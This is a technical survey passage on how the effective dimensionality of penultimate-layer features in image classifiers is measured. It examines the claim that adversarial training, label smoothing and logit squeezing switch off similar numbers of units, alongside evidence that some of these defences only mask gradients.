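# Effective feature dimensionality in neural networks under adversarial and regularised training

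## The penultimate layer and how its dimensions are counted

A neural network that classifies images passes each image through a stack of layers and outputs one score per class. The penultimate layer is the last hidden layer before those scores. Its outputs for a single image form a feature vector, with one number for each unit in the layer. This vector has 512 numbers in ResNet-18, a common image network, and 2,048 in the deeper ResNet-50. The designer chooses the layer's width before training, but training determines how much of the available space the feature vectors occupy, which is often only a small part. For example, a layer of 512 units can produce feature vectors that all lie on, or very near, a flat ten-dimensional slice of the 512-dimensional space. The effective dimension of the layer is the number of dimensions that its feature vectors use. There are several ways to count it,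 depending on what "use" means.

Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)=\max(0,a)$. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector of an input $x$, the final linear classifier computes

$$z = W h(x) + b,$$

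with one row of $W$ for each class. The entries of $z$ are the logits. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the correct class receives a low probability. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, treat the penultimate outputs as the features of the training points. This is convenient, because everything after them is then an ordinary linear classifier.

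That last linear step limits what the classifier can use. With ten classes, $W$ has ten rows, so the features in a 512-unit layer can vary along at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. *i-RevNet* (2018), a study of invertible networks, places the variation that matters for a 1,000-class problem in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions, however large the last layer is. The number of dimensions the features vary in and the number the classifier needs are separate quantities, but experiments report both as "dimension".

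### Adversarial training and the two questions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to a human, so that the network misclassifies it. Adversarial training puts such inputs into the training process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

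Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $L$ the loss, $y$ the correct label and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of permitted perturbations, typically all those that change no pixel by more than some $\varepsilon$. The inner maximisation searches for the permitted perturbation that most increases the loss on each image, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the loss low under those perturbations.

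Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a point near $x$, often a random one, and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into the permitted set ($\Pi$). An ordinary training step then updates the weights using the perturbed image. To check whether PGD finds bad enough perturbations, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual images. It ended at many different points, but the final losses were tightly concentrated, which suggests, though it doesn't guarantee, that a gradient-based attacker would seldom do much better. This experimental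 evidence has held up well enough that *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) still starts from the same min-max problem and uses ten PGD steps per image on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimated that training against strong attacks is 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary training, and looked for regularisers that have the same effect with less computation. A regulariser is an addition to training that favours some solutions over others that fit the labels equally well. They tried label smoothing, which trains towards targets that give some probability to the wrong classes, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. In the penultimate layer, they found that adversarial training and both substitutes left about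 400 units effectively inactive, and they concluded that all three reduce the layer's effective dimension.

Does adversarial training still shrink the feature space when its dimension is measured in other ways? Do different regularisers, including weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM, which trains against small worst-case changes to the weights), shrink it in the same way, or do they only produce similar counts? Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. Capacity there means the size of the network, so the finding doesn't show that robust features occupy more dimensions. The dimension of the feature vectors is also distinct from that of the weights, parameters or inputs.

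### Counting units

The quickest way to count dimensions is to check each unit separately. An inactive, or dead, unit outputs zero on every input tested, so it passes nothing to the classifier. A ReLU unit is inactive when its weighted sum is never positive on those inputs.

Many researchers relax the exact zero, and they do so in different ways. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, count a ReLU as active if it reaches, on at least one training example, 5% of the largest value in the whole feature matrix. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use averages instead of peaks. Their dormancy score for unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units is

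$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|},$$

and a unit is $\tau$-dormant if $s_i\le\tau$. The denominator is the mean activity of the layer, so the scores average 1 (the paper describes them as summing to 1, which doesn't match the formula). A threshold of 0.1 therefore picks out units with at most a tenth of the layer's mean activity. Sokar and colleagues set $\tau=0$ when they demonstrate the phenomenon, and 0.025 or 0.1 when they select units to reset.

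A unit can be active by its peak output but dormant by its average. For example, in a layer with mean activity 1, a unit that outputs 20 on one image in a thousand and zero on the rest has an average of 0.02, so it is dormant at $\tau=0.025$. By the 5% rule it is active, unless some other value in the layer exceeds 400. A detector for a rare kind of image would behave this way, so the choice of criterion determines whether rare features are counted.

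Shafahi and colleagues sum the absolute output of each unit over all test images and judge from the plotted sums which units are effectively inactive, without giving a numerical cut-off. The sums also depend on scale. If a regulariser makes every activation ten times smaller, more units fall below any fixed cut-off, even though the activations keep the same relative sizes. The dormancy score avoids this problem because it divides by the layer's mean.

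In a supervised control experiment by Sokar and colleagues, the number of dormant units in an unregularised network fell as it trained on CIFAR-10 with fixed labels. The number rose only when they kept reshuffling the labels. A large block of inactive units in an image classifier therefore needs an explanation other than long training alone.

Even an exact count of units would not show how they relate to one another. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) objects to treating single units as the elements of a representation, because units carry redundant information and one feature may be spread over several of them. It instead uses principal component analysis to find directions in feature space.

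### Counting directions

The feature vectors of $n$ inputs, with their mean subtracted, form the rows of a matrix $\Phi$. The covariance matrix is $C=\frac1n\Phi^\top\Phi$. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, which are perpendicular directions in feature space, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d\ge0$ are the variances of the features along those directions. The singular values of $\Phi$ are $\sigma_i=\sqrt{n\lambda_i}$, so they carry the same information on another scale.

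The textbook measure of dimension is the rank, the number of non-zero eigenvalues. It is nearly useless on real data because even slight Gaussian noise gives a matrix full rank almost surely, whatever its rank was before, as Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*. They instead use the numerical rank, which counts only singular values above a set fraction of the largest one. They apply it to the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, not to the features themselves. The other measures also ignore very small eigenvalues, but in different ways.

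The PCA count fixes a share $q$ of the variance and asks how many components reach it:

$$k_q=\min\Big\{k:\ \sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i\ \ge\ q\sum_i\lambda_i\Big\}.$$

Andriushchenko and colleagues use $q=99\%$ and call the result the feature rank. They note that it isn't the mathematical rank, but prefer it because a sensible share of variance is easier to choose than a sensible cut-off on singular values.

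A different family of measures avoids cut-offs. Del Giudice (2020) gives the idea in plain terms: a set of correlated variables is equivalent to some number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance, and that number need not be whole. The participation ratio is the version that neuroscientists use most:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals $D$ if $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count of the non-zero eigenvalues. Adding a tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely raises the participation ratio. The paper also cites a finding that a number of top principal components equal to the participation ratio usually explains 70–80% of the variance, so the ratio should be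 well below the number of components needed to explain 95%.

The effective rank comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, turn the singular values into shares that sum to 1 and take the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_k\sigma_k}.$$

They prove that the result lies between 1 and the rank. It equals 1 when only one singular value is non-zero, and equals the rank when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Rotating the feature space or multiplying every feature by the same constant does not change it.

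The stable rank is the simplest of the family, the total variance divided by the largest variance: $\mathrm{srank}=\sum_i\lambda_i/\lambda_1$. A single dominant direction pulls it close to 1, however many smaller directions there are. For any spectrum,

$$\mathrm{srank}\le\mathrm{PR}\le\mathrm{erank}\le\mathrm{rank},$$

because each measure further to the left gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues.

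These measures use only the features, whereas the classification dimension of Feng and colleagues also uses the labels and the trained classifier. They project the feature vectors onto the top $k$ principal components, pass the projections to the classifier, and find the smallest $k$ that preserves a stated share of the accuracy. At a 95% share, on the 1,000-class ImageNet photographs, ResNet-18 needed 149 of its 512 dimensions and ResNet-50 needed 131 of its 2,048. The layer in ResNet-50 is four times as wide but needed slightly fewer dimensions, so width is a poor guide to the number needed. Huang and colleagues apply the measure to adversarially trained networks with a stricter 99% share of clean accuracy, and add a variant that selects the $k$ with the best accuracy under attack.

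### One spectrum, five answers

Suppose a layer has six units, and the covariance of its features has eigenvalues 6, 3, 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. The total variance is 10.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | four eigenvalues are non-zero | 4 |
| Effective rank | singular-value shares 0.450, 0.318, 0.174, 0.058; entropy 1.19 | 3.3 |
| PCA count at 95% | cumulative variance 60%, 90%, 99% | 3 |
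| Participation ratio | 100 / (36 + 9 + 0.81 + 0.01) | 2.2 |
| Stable rank | 10 / 6 | 1.7 |

All of these counts are valid. The PCA count depends on its threshold and is 2 at 90%, 3 at 95% or 99%, and 4 at 99.9%. The effective rank depends on which matrix is used. It is 3.3 when computed from the singular values of the feature matrix, but 2.5 when computed from the covariance matrix, because squaring the singular values exaggerates the differences between them. Roy and Vetterli define the measure for any matrix and illustrate it on covariance matrices, so both values are legitimate effective ranks.

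The name "effective rank" can mislead, because papers use it for different quantities. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the "effective ranks" of most layers in its largest ResNet fall to zero during training. Here the term means a theory-driven measure of a feature matrix rescaled by the sizes of the network's weights, not Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, which can't go below 1.

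The table omits the classification dimension because no spectrum determines it. It is 1 if the classes differ only along the first component, and 4 if they differ only along the fourth, which holds 1% of the variance. In the second case, a PCA count at 95% discards the only direction that separates the classes. Real networks seem to be closer to the first case. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) trained simple classifiers on the top components of each block of a convolutional network. In the later half of the network, the components that sufficed for 90% of the accuracy held only 20–40% of the variance. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead kept enough components to hold 95% of the variance and measured the accuracy. This took 16 components in ResNet-18, where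 accuracy fell from 86.84% to 86.80%, and 14 and 15 in two other architectures. The study concludes that the remaining dimensions are noise, but the experiment shows only that they make almost no difference to accuracy on that test. They might still matter for altered inputs or another task. *i-RevNet* warns that a classifier trained with labels can rely on directions that the network has contracted and that PCA would miss.

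Measures can also disagree about whether dimensionality rises or falls, which matters more here than disagreement about the size of the change. Suppose a second, wider layer has features with one eigenvalue of 8 and twenty of 0.1, again totalling 10. Compared with the six-unit layer, the PCA count at 95% rises from 3 to 16 and the effective rank from 3.3 to 14.7, while the participation ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.6. If a regulariser turned the first spectrum into the second, two laboratories studying the same network could report opposite effects: a fivefold expansion of the feature space by the PCA count, or a compression by the participation ratio.

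### Why active units only bound the rank

The six-unit spectrum doesn't determine how many units are active. In the simplest arrangement, four units vary independently with variances 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, and two are dead. If the strongest unit and one dead unit instead both output the strongest unit's original signal divided by $\sqrt2$, each has variance 3 and their covariance is 3, so the pair still contributes eigenvalues 6 and 0. Pairing the second-strongest unit with the other dead unit in the same way makes all six units active without changing the spectrum.

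An inactive unit gives a column of zeros in the feature matrix, so the rank can't exceed the number of active units. It can be far lower. Imagine ten non-negative quantities that vary from image to image, and 512 units that each output a different positively weighted sum of them. Every unit is active and the features span ten dimensions. Something close to this occurs in practice. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Andriushchenko and colleagues, standard training left all the ReLUs in the last block of a ResNet-18 active, yet the 99% PCA count at the last block fell to about ten, the number of classes. (That is a sign of neural collapse, the late-training state in which each class's feature vectors gather at one point.)

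A rise in the number of inactive units doesn't imply a fall in dimension. If a layer of 1,024 units loses 400 of them, the remaining 624 can still hold features that spanned only thirty dimensions. And the number of active units limits the dimension only if the inactive ones output exactly zero. Units counted as inactive because they fall below a 5% threshold or a dormancy threshold still vary a little, and each can add a dimension to the rank, though only a small amount to the participation ratio.

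### What else moves the numbers

ReLU outputs are never negative, so their mean is usually far from zero, and subtracting it can change the measured dimension. Suppose the six-unit features also have a mean vector of squared length 90, pointing in a direction along which they don't vary. Without centring, the mean adds an eigenvalue of 90. The participation ratio drops from 2.2 to 1.2 and the 95% PCA count from 3 to 2, while the rank rises from 4 to 5. Chun and colleagues therefore define separate centred and uncentred versions. They also distinguish centring each unit across inputs from centring each input across units, which generally give different answers. Centring each unit across inputs is normally the appropriate choice for studying feature dimension.

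Sample size has a similar effect and is easier to overlook. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate law for the participation ratio measured on $P$ inputs and $Q$ recorded units, when the true value is $\gamma$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\Big]\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1\gamma.$$

The law assumes centred data with feature vectors of roughly equal length. Neuroscientists record only a few of many neurons, but anyone with a copy of a network can record every unit, so for a network of fixed width the $1/Q$ term drops out and $\gamma$ is the layer's true participation ratio. With 100 inputs, true ratios of 10 and 100 give measured values of about 9 and 50, which reduces a tenfold difference between layers to less than sixfold. With ten thousand inputs, the measured values would be roughly 10 and 99. Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms in the sums where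 the same input appears twice, and remove most of it by averaging only over distinct inputs.

Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio towards the full width of the layer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which measures the dimension of averaged token representations in transformers, shows that this happens because estimation noise adds nearly the same variance to every direction. The noise variance differed by a factor of 700 between its training runs. The paper recommends quoting an absolute figure only together with the sample that produced it. An image classifier normally gives the same features each time it is run on the same image, so this noise is absent unless the experimenter averages over random crops or adds noise to the inputs. Sample size still matters for image classifiers. Andriushchenko and colleagues computed PCA counts from 10,240 images for CIFAR-10, 12,800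 for ImageNet and 1,280 for an image–text task, so their counts can be used to compare models within each task, but comparing them across tasks is risky.

The count can also depend on which inputs are used. Adding images can raise the number of units counted as active but never lower it, so a count on 50,000 training images isn't directly comparable with one on 10,000 test images. The PCA count seems to depend little on whether the images come from the training or test set, since Andriushchenko and colleagues found nearly the same values on both. For adversarially trained networks, the images can also be clean or perturbed, and the features of the two may not occupy the same directions. Huang and colleagues take the principal components from clean images and project the features of attacked images onto them, so their measurement misses any variation that the attack creates outside those components.

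The dimension also depends on whether it is measured before or after the ReLU. A unit whose weighted sum is always negative may vary a great deal before the ReLU but always outputs zero after it, which lowers the dimension. The ReLU can also raise the dimension. Two units with weighted sums $s$ and $-s$, where $s$ is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, span one dimension before the ReLU because each is the other with its sign flipped. Afterwards they span two, because one is zero whenever the other is positive. Some networks, such as vision transformers, use smoother activations that seldom output an exact zero, so the count of inactive units depends entirely on the threshold.

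A subtler problem comes from the units' scales. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten increases its output tenfold but leaves the logits unchanged on every input. In the version of the example with four active units, rescaling them this way to equal variance raises the participation ratio from 2.2 to 4 and the 95% PCA count from 3 to 4, although the network still computes the same function. Such rescaling doesn't change the rank or which units are exactly inactive, but it can change every measure based on variance. A regulariser that acts on the sizes of weights, such as weight decay, also affects the units' relative scales, so part of a change in participation ratio may reflect this rather than a change in what the network can distinguish.

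Last, a small dimension means little without a baseline, because ordinary training already produces low-dimensional features. Nar and colleagues trained a four-layer network to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. With gradient descent and momentum, the penultimate features had rank 2. When they switched to the Adam optimiser or added batch normalisation (which rescales activations during training), about 20 of 84 components held almost all the variance. Changing the optimiser made roughly a tenfold difference with the same data and loss.

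### Whether two networks lost the same thing

Suppose every choice above is the same for two networks, and adversarial training and label smoothing both reduce the PCA count from 40 to 20. The two methods may have removed the same twenty directions or largely different ones. The count gives only the number of directions that remain, so telling these cases apart requires comparing the representations themselves.

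The numbering of units is arbitrary, so unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in another, and the networks can't be compared unit by unit. Instead, we can run both networks on the same $n$ inputs. Each unit then gives a column of $n$ responses, which is a point in an $n$-dimensional space that the two networks share. The columns of each centred feature matrix span a subspace of that space, and the two subspaces can be compared even if the layers have different widths.

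Principal angles compare the two networks' subspaces geometrically. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of $Q_A^\top Q_B$ are the cosines of the angles. An angle of zero marks a direction that both networks represent, and an angle of 90° marks a direction that one network represents and the other lacks entirely.

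Centred kernel alignment (CKA) condenses the comparison into one number. For centred feature matrices $X$ and $Y$, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 when the two sets of features agree up to a rotation and an overall scale, and 0 when no feature in one correlates with any feature in the other.

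CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, while principal angles weight all directions equally. Suppose two networks both have the earlier spectrum, with eigenvalues 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1. If they share only the strongest direction and the other three are unrelated, the principal angles are one zero and three right angles. CKA is $36/45.82$, or 0.79, which looks like strong agreement. If they instead share the three weaker directions and differ in the strongest, the angles are three zeros and one right angle, and CKA falls to 0.21. Because principal angles treat a direction with 1% of the variance like one with 60%, they respond to small differences and also to noise.

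For that reason, one usually reduces each network to its leading components before computing angles, which again requires choosing a threshold. The comparison also needs enough inputs. On 600 inputs, two full-rank 512-unit layers span 512-dimensional subspaces of a 600-dimensional space, so they must share at least 424 dimensions. The angles would then suggest close agreement even between networks that have learned nothing in common.

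A test of whether two regularisers remove the same directions also needs the unregularised network, to show which of its directions each regularised network has dropped. Comparing only the directions they keep isn't enough, because these can overlap heavily when both networks still have to separate the same ten classes. The test also needs to measure how much networks differ by chance, by comparing two trained with the same regulariser from different random starting weights. If an adversarially trained network and a label-smoothed one differ no more than two adversarially trained networks do, it is reasonable to say that both methods remove the same directions, which matching counts of inactive units can't establish.

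## Inactive units after adversarial training, label smoothing and logit squeezing

The claim that adversarial training and two regularisers that take less compute, label smoothing and logit squeezing, similarly reduce the effective dimension of the penultimate layer comes from one appendix of a paper by Shafahi and colleagues. They set out to learn how adversarial training makes a classifier robust rather than to measure dimension, and they began with a simple estimate of how far an image must be perturbed before the classifier changes its label.

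### The logit gap and the gradient gap

Let $z_y$ be the logit of the correct class and $z_j$ the logit of another class. If a perturbation $\delta$ is small enough for the network to behave linearly, it changes each logit by the product of $\delta$ and that logit's gradient with respect to the pixels. The network switches to class $j$ when

$$z_y+\delta^\top\nabla_x z_y \;<\; z_j+\delta^\top\nabla_x z_j .$$

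Write $g=\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_j$ for the difference between the gradients, and the condition becomes $z_y-z_j<-\delta^\top g$. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ does best by moving every pixel the full distance against the sign of $g$, so $\delta=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g)$. The right-hand side is then $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute entries. The attack succeeds once $\varepsilon$ exceeds

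$$\varepsilon_L=\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_j\|_1}.$$

The perturbation needed to change the label is the logit gap (the correct logit's lead) divided by the gradient gap. If the logit gap is 6 and the gradient gap is 20, the label changes at a perturbation of 0.3. Reducing the logit gap to 3 and the gradient gap to 5 raises this to 0.6, so a less confident network can be harder to attack successfully.

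Shafahi and colleagues checked the estimate by comparing the share of images with $\varepsilon_L$ above the permitted perturbation with the network's accuracy under a real attack of that size. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the estimated accuracy was 54.97% and the measured accuracy was 56.22%. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the figures were 56.73% and 95.25%. They call this a good ballpark approximation, which seems generous for MNIST, where the attacker may change each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear approximation can't be expected to hold over that distance. They also used MNIST when they counted units.

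By this formula, a network can become more robust by widening the logit gap, shrinking the gradients, or aligning them so that an attacker can't lower the correct logit without lowering the others too. On both datasets, adversarial training narrowed the logit gap but narrowed the gradient gap far more, so $\varepsilon_L$ rose. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the two gaps were linked, since adversarial training never reduced one without the other. If so, a penalty that shrank the logits directly might also shrink the gradients, with a fraction of the computation.

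However, dividing every logit by ten also divides the logit gap and the gradient gap by ten, so $\varepsilon_L$ and every predicted label stay the same. A network can satisfy a penalty on large logits simply by scaling down its final weights. Smaller logits help only if training reaches them in some other way, and the formula doesn't show whether it will. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) uses the same gradient-gap argument but makes the more cautious claim of extra robustness "at least against gradient-based attack methods".

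### Two ways to shrink the logits

Ordinary training uses one-hot targets, which put probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on the others. Label smoothing mixes that target with a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes:

$$y_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{one-hot}}+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With ten classes and $\alpha=0.2$, the correct class gets 0.82 and each wrong class 0.02. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, show what this does to the loss. The smoothed cross-entropy equals the ordinary one plus $\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{j\ne y}(z_y-z_j)$, a direct charge on the logit gaps. The ordinary loss always rewards a wider gap, though less and less, so the two terms balance at a finite value. Setting the derivative to zero, with all the gaps equal, gives

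$$z_y-z_j=\log\Big(1+\frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

The formula gives 3.7 for $\alpha=0.2$ and only 0.4 for $\alpha=0.95$, the strongest setting Shafahi and colleagues tried. Measured logits roughly follow the formula. In Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, they ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from −0.08 to 0.7 at $\alpha=0.9$.

Logit squeezing leaves the targets alone and penalises the logits themselves:

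$$\min_\theta\ \sum_k L(\theta,X_k,Y_k)+\beta\,\|z(X_k)\|_F,$$

where $X_k$ is a batch of images with labels $Y_k$, $z(X_k)$ is the matrix of their logits and $\beta$ sets the strength. The method was a by-product. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, were testing a penalty that pulls the logits of an image towards those of its adversarial version. As a control they paired random clean images instead, usually of different classes, and to their surprise this also gave high accuracy under attack. They guessed that the pairing worked by making logits smaller, tried penalising the size directly, and got better results on MNIST. Their best results with random pairs depended on adding Gaussian noise to the training images, and noise turns out to matter a great deal to the unit counts too.

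### Four hundred inactive units

Shafahi and colleagues found that label smoothing and logit squeezing affected logits and gradients much as adversarial training did. In the appendix, they tested whether the resemblance extended to features by using summed activations to identify inactive units among the 1,024 penultimate units of MNIST networks. After natural training (on unaltered images), every unit was active for at least some images. About 400 units were inactive after adversarial training, and about as many after label smoothing with $\alpha=0.2$ or logit squeezing with $\beta=0.5$, each combined with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that adversarial training stops networks from using features that an adversary can exploit.

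The observation is striking, but the evidence for it is thin. Shafahi and colleagues tested one network per method on a small, easy dataset, so it is unclear how much the count would vary between runs of the same method. They report no PCA count or other variance-based measure for these networks, so the claim about dimension rests on the unit count alone. They also do not compare what the lost units had responded to.

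Summed activations depend on scale, which is a particular concern with logit squeezing because a network can make its logits smaller partly by shrinking its penultimate features. A count of exact zeros would distinguish inactive units from units with small activations, but the appendix gives only the sums.

### What the Gaussian noise contributes

Both regularised networks in the count were also trained on noisy images, so the inactive units can't simply be attributed to the regularisers. Shafahi and colleagues plot a network trained with noise alone, but they don't state how many of its units were inactive. They attribute the loss of 400 units to the combinations of noise and a regulariser, which implies that noise alone switched off fewer. If noise alone switched off 300, for example, the resemblance to adversarial training would be mostly an effect of training on altered images, which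 adversarial training also does. Label smoothing alone changes the features too, but the plot has no network with a regulariser and no noise, so it can show only what a regulariser adds to noise.

The robustness figures include every combination. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes gradients through the target network. In the transfer test, the attacker builds the adversarial images on a separate, naturally trained network and then runs them on the target network.

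| MNIST training | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD, 40 steps | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.5 only (two runs) | 99.1%, 99.2% | 11.2%, 11.8% | 89.4%, 89.7% |
| Label smoothing 0.2, no noise | 99.4% | 0.0% | 29.3% |
| Label smoothing 0.2, noise 0.5 | 99.2% | 76.8% | 89.5% |
| Logit squeezing 0.5, noise 0.5 | 99.2% | 72.4% | 89.5% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.2% | 96.8% |

Without noise, label smoothing gave 0% accuracy under white-box attack, even when $\alpha$ was raised to 0.75 or 0.95. Logit squeezing without noise was worse, as the network at $\beta=2$ reached only 64% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

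Shafahi and colleagues explain the interaction between label smoothing and noise through the logit gap and the gradient gap. Label smoothing alone narrows the gradient gap, but the logit gap collapses, which cancels the benefit. Noise alone widens the logit gap and slightly narrows the gradient gap. Together they narrow the gradient gap dramatically. The paper proposes that a regulariser imposes small gradients only at the training images, and that noise extends this effect to nearby inputs, where adversarial images lie.

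The results in the transfer column suggest another explanation, gradient masking, in which the regulariser only makes the network's gradients less useful for constructing attacks. Adding label smoothing to noise raised white-box accuracy by 65 points but left transfer accuracy almost unchanged. If the regulariser had removed exploitable features, accuracy against transferred attacks should have risen at least a little.

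### Robustness under stronger attacks

On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues trained wide residual networks with much stronger penalties and allowed perturbations of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. With $\beta=10$ and noise of standard deviation 30, the logit-squeezed network kept 52.30% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss and 49.73% when the attack used the difference between logits. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.84% and 46.90% under the same two attacks. The squeezed network was also more accurate on clean images, at 90.49% against 87.25%.

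More attack steps reduced the squeezed network's lead. Its accuracy against attacks on the logit-difference loss fell from 49.73% at 20 steps to 45.33% at 40, 42.36% at 100 and 40.94% at 1,000. Shafahi and colleagues concede that it is less robust than the adversarially trained network against such attacks, but they argue that its gradients aren't masked. Nine random restarts lowered its accuracy by only a few points, an attack with no limit on the perturbation reduced it to 0%, and the loss surface around eight images looked smooth. These checks rule out a complete failure of PGD but don't show that nine restarts are enough. The label smoothing results also call for caution, because accuracy with $\alpha=0.95$ and the same noise was 53.93% against one loss and 40.68% against the other.

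Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested logit squeezing against a much stronger attack. Their MNIST network had the same architecture, nominal penalty (0.5) and noise (0.5) as the logit-squeezed network in the unit count. Its accuracy under the usual 40-step attack was 70.6%, close to the 72.4% in the table above, so the two networks are probably much alike. When the step size was raised from 0.01 to about 0.2 and the attack was run for 200 steps with 10,000 restarts, accuracy fell to 5.0%. The same change lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network only from 95.2% to 88.0%. Restarts matter because, as the paper's plots show, logit squeezing leaves a distorted loss surface with many local peaks, and for some images only a few of the 10,000 starting points lead to a misclassification.

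Label smoothing without noise does no better. Fu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at $\alpha=0.9$ that kept 74.83% accuracy under 20-step PGD, well above their adversarially trained baseline. An attack that chooses its starting points to vary the logits reduced this accuracy to 0.15%.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Imbalanced Gradients* how PGD, the ordinary attack, goes wrong. An attacker can change a label by lowering the correct logit or raising a rival one, and PGD follows the sum of the two gradients. Label smoothing trains the wrong-class logits towards a common value, which makes their gradients small, so the correct logit's gradient dominates and can point the wrong way. In a one-dimensional example, lowering the correct logit moves the input to the right, where the label never changes, although a short move to the left would raise the rival logit enough to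 change it. Their attack targets one logit alone for its first 20 steps, alternating between the two across restarts, and then targets the difference between them.

| Evaluation | Network | Ordinary PGD | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues, MNIST | Logit squeezing and noise | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| | Adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| Mosbach and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing and noise | 27.0% | 1.7% |
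| | Adversarial training | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Fu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing 0.9 | 74.8% | 0.2% |
| | Adversarial training | 51.2% | 49.1% |
| Ma and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing 0.5 | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| | Adversarial training | 45.3% | 44.7% |
| | Adversarial training and label smoothing 0.5 | 51.2% | 44.5% |

Accuracies are comparable only within an evaluation, because the attacks differ, and Mosbach and colleagues allowed twice the usual perturbation on CIFAR-10. The pattern is still clear. Even when added to adversarial training, label smoothing raised accuracy by nearly six points against PGD but gave no gain against the stronger attack. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately produces this effect by combining label smoothing with single-step adversarial training and a large random start to build a network whose gradients mislead attackers.

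The failure also exposes a weakness in the gap formula. The formula uses only the gradients at the image, so a network with a small gradient gap there gets a high $\varepsilon_L$, regardless of how the gradients change nearby.

None of these three evaluations covers label smoothing with noise, one of the combinations in the unit count. The CIFAR-10 network that fell to 40.94% also had a much stronger penalty than the ones Mosbach and colleagues broke. The evidence is close to direct for logit squeezing on MNIST, where networks with about 400 inactive units apparently include one that keeps 88% accuracy under a strong attack and one that keeps 5%. If adversarial training switches units off because an adversary could exploit them, logit squeezing must either do so for another reason or switch off the wrong units.

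### Inactive units in other experiments

Robust training and SAM both create inactive units. Several groups have studied adversarially trained networks in particular, and their results only partly agree.

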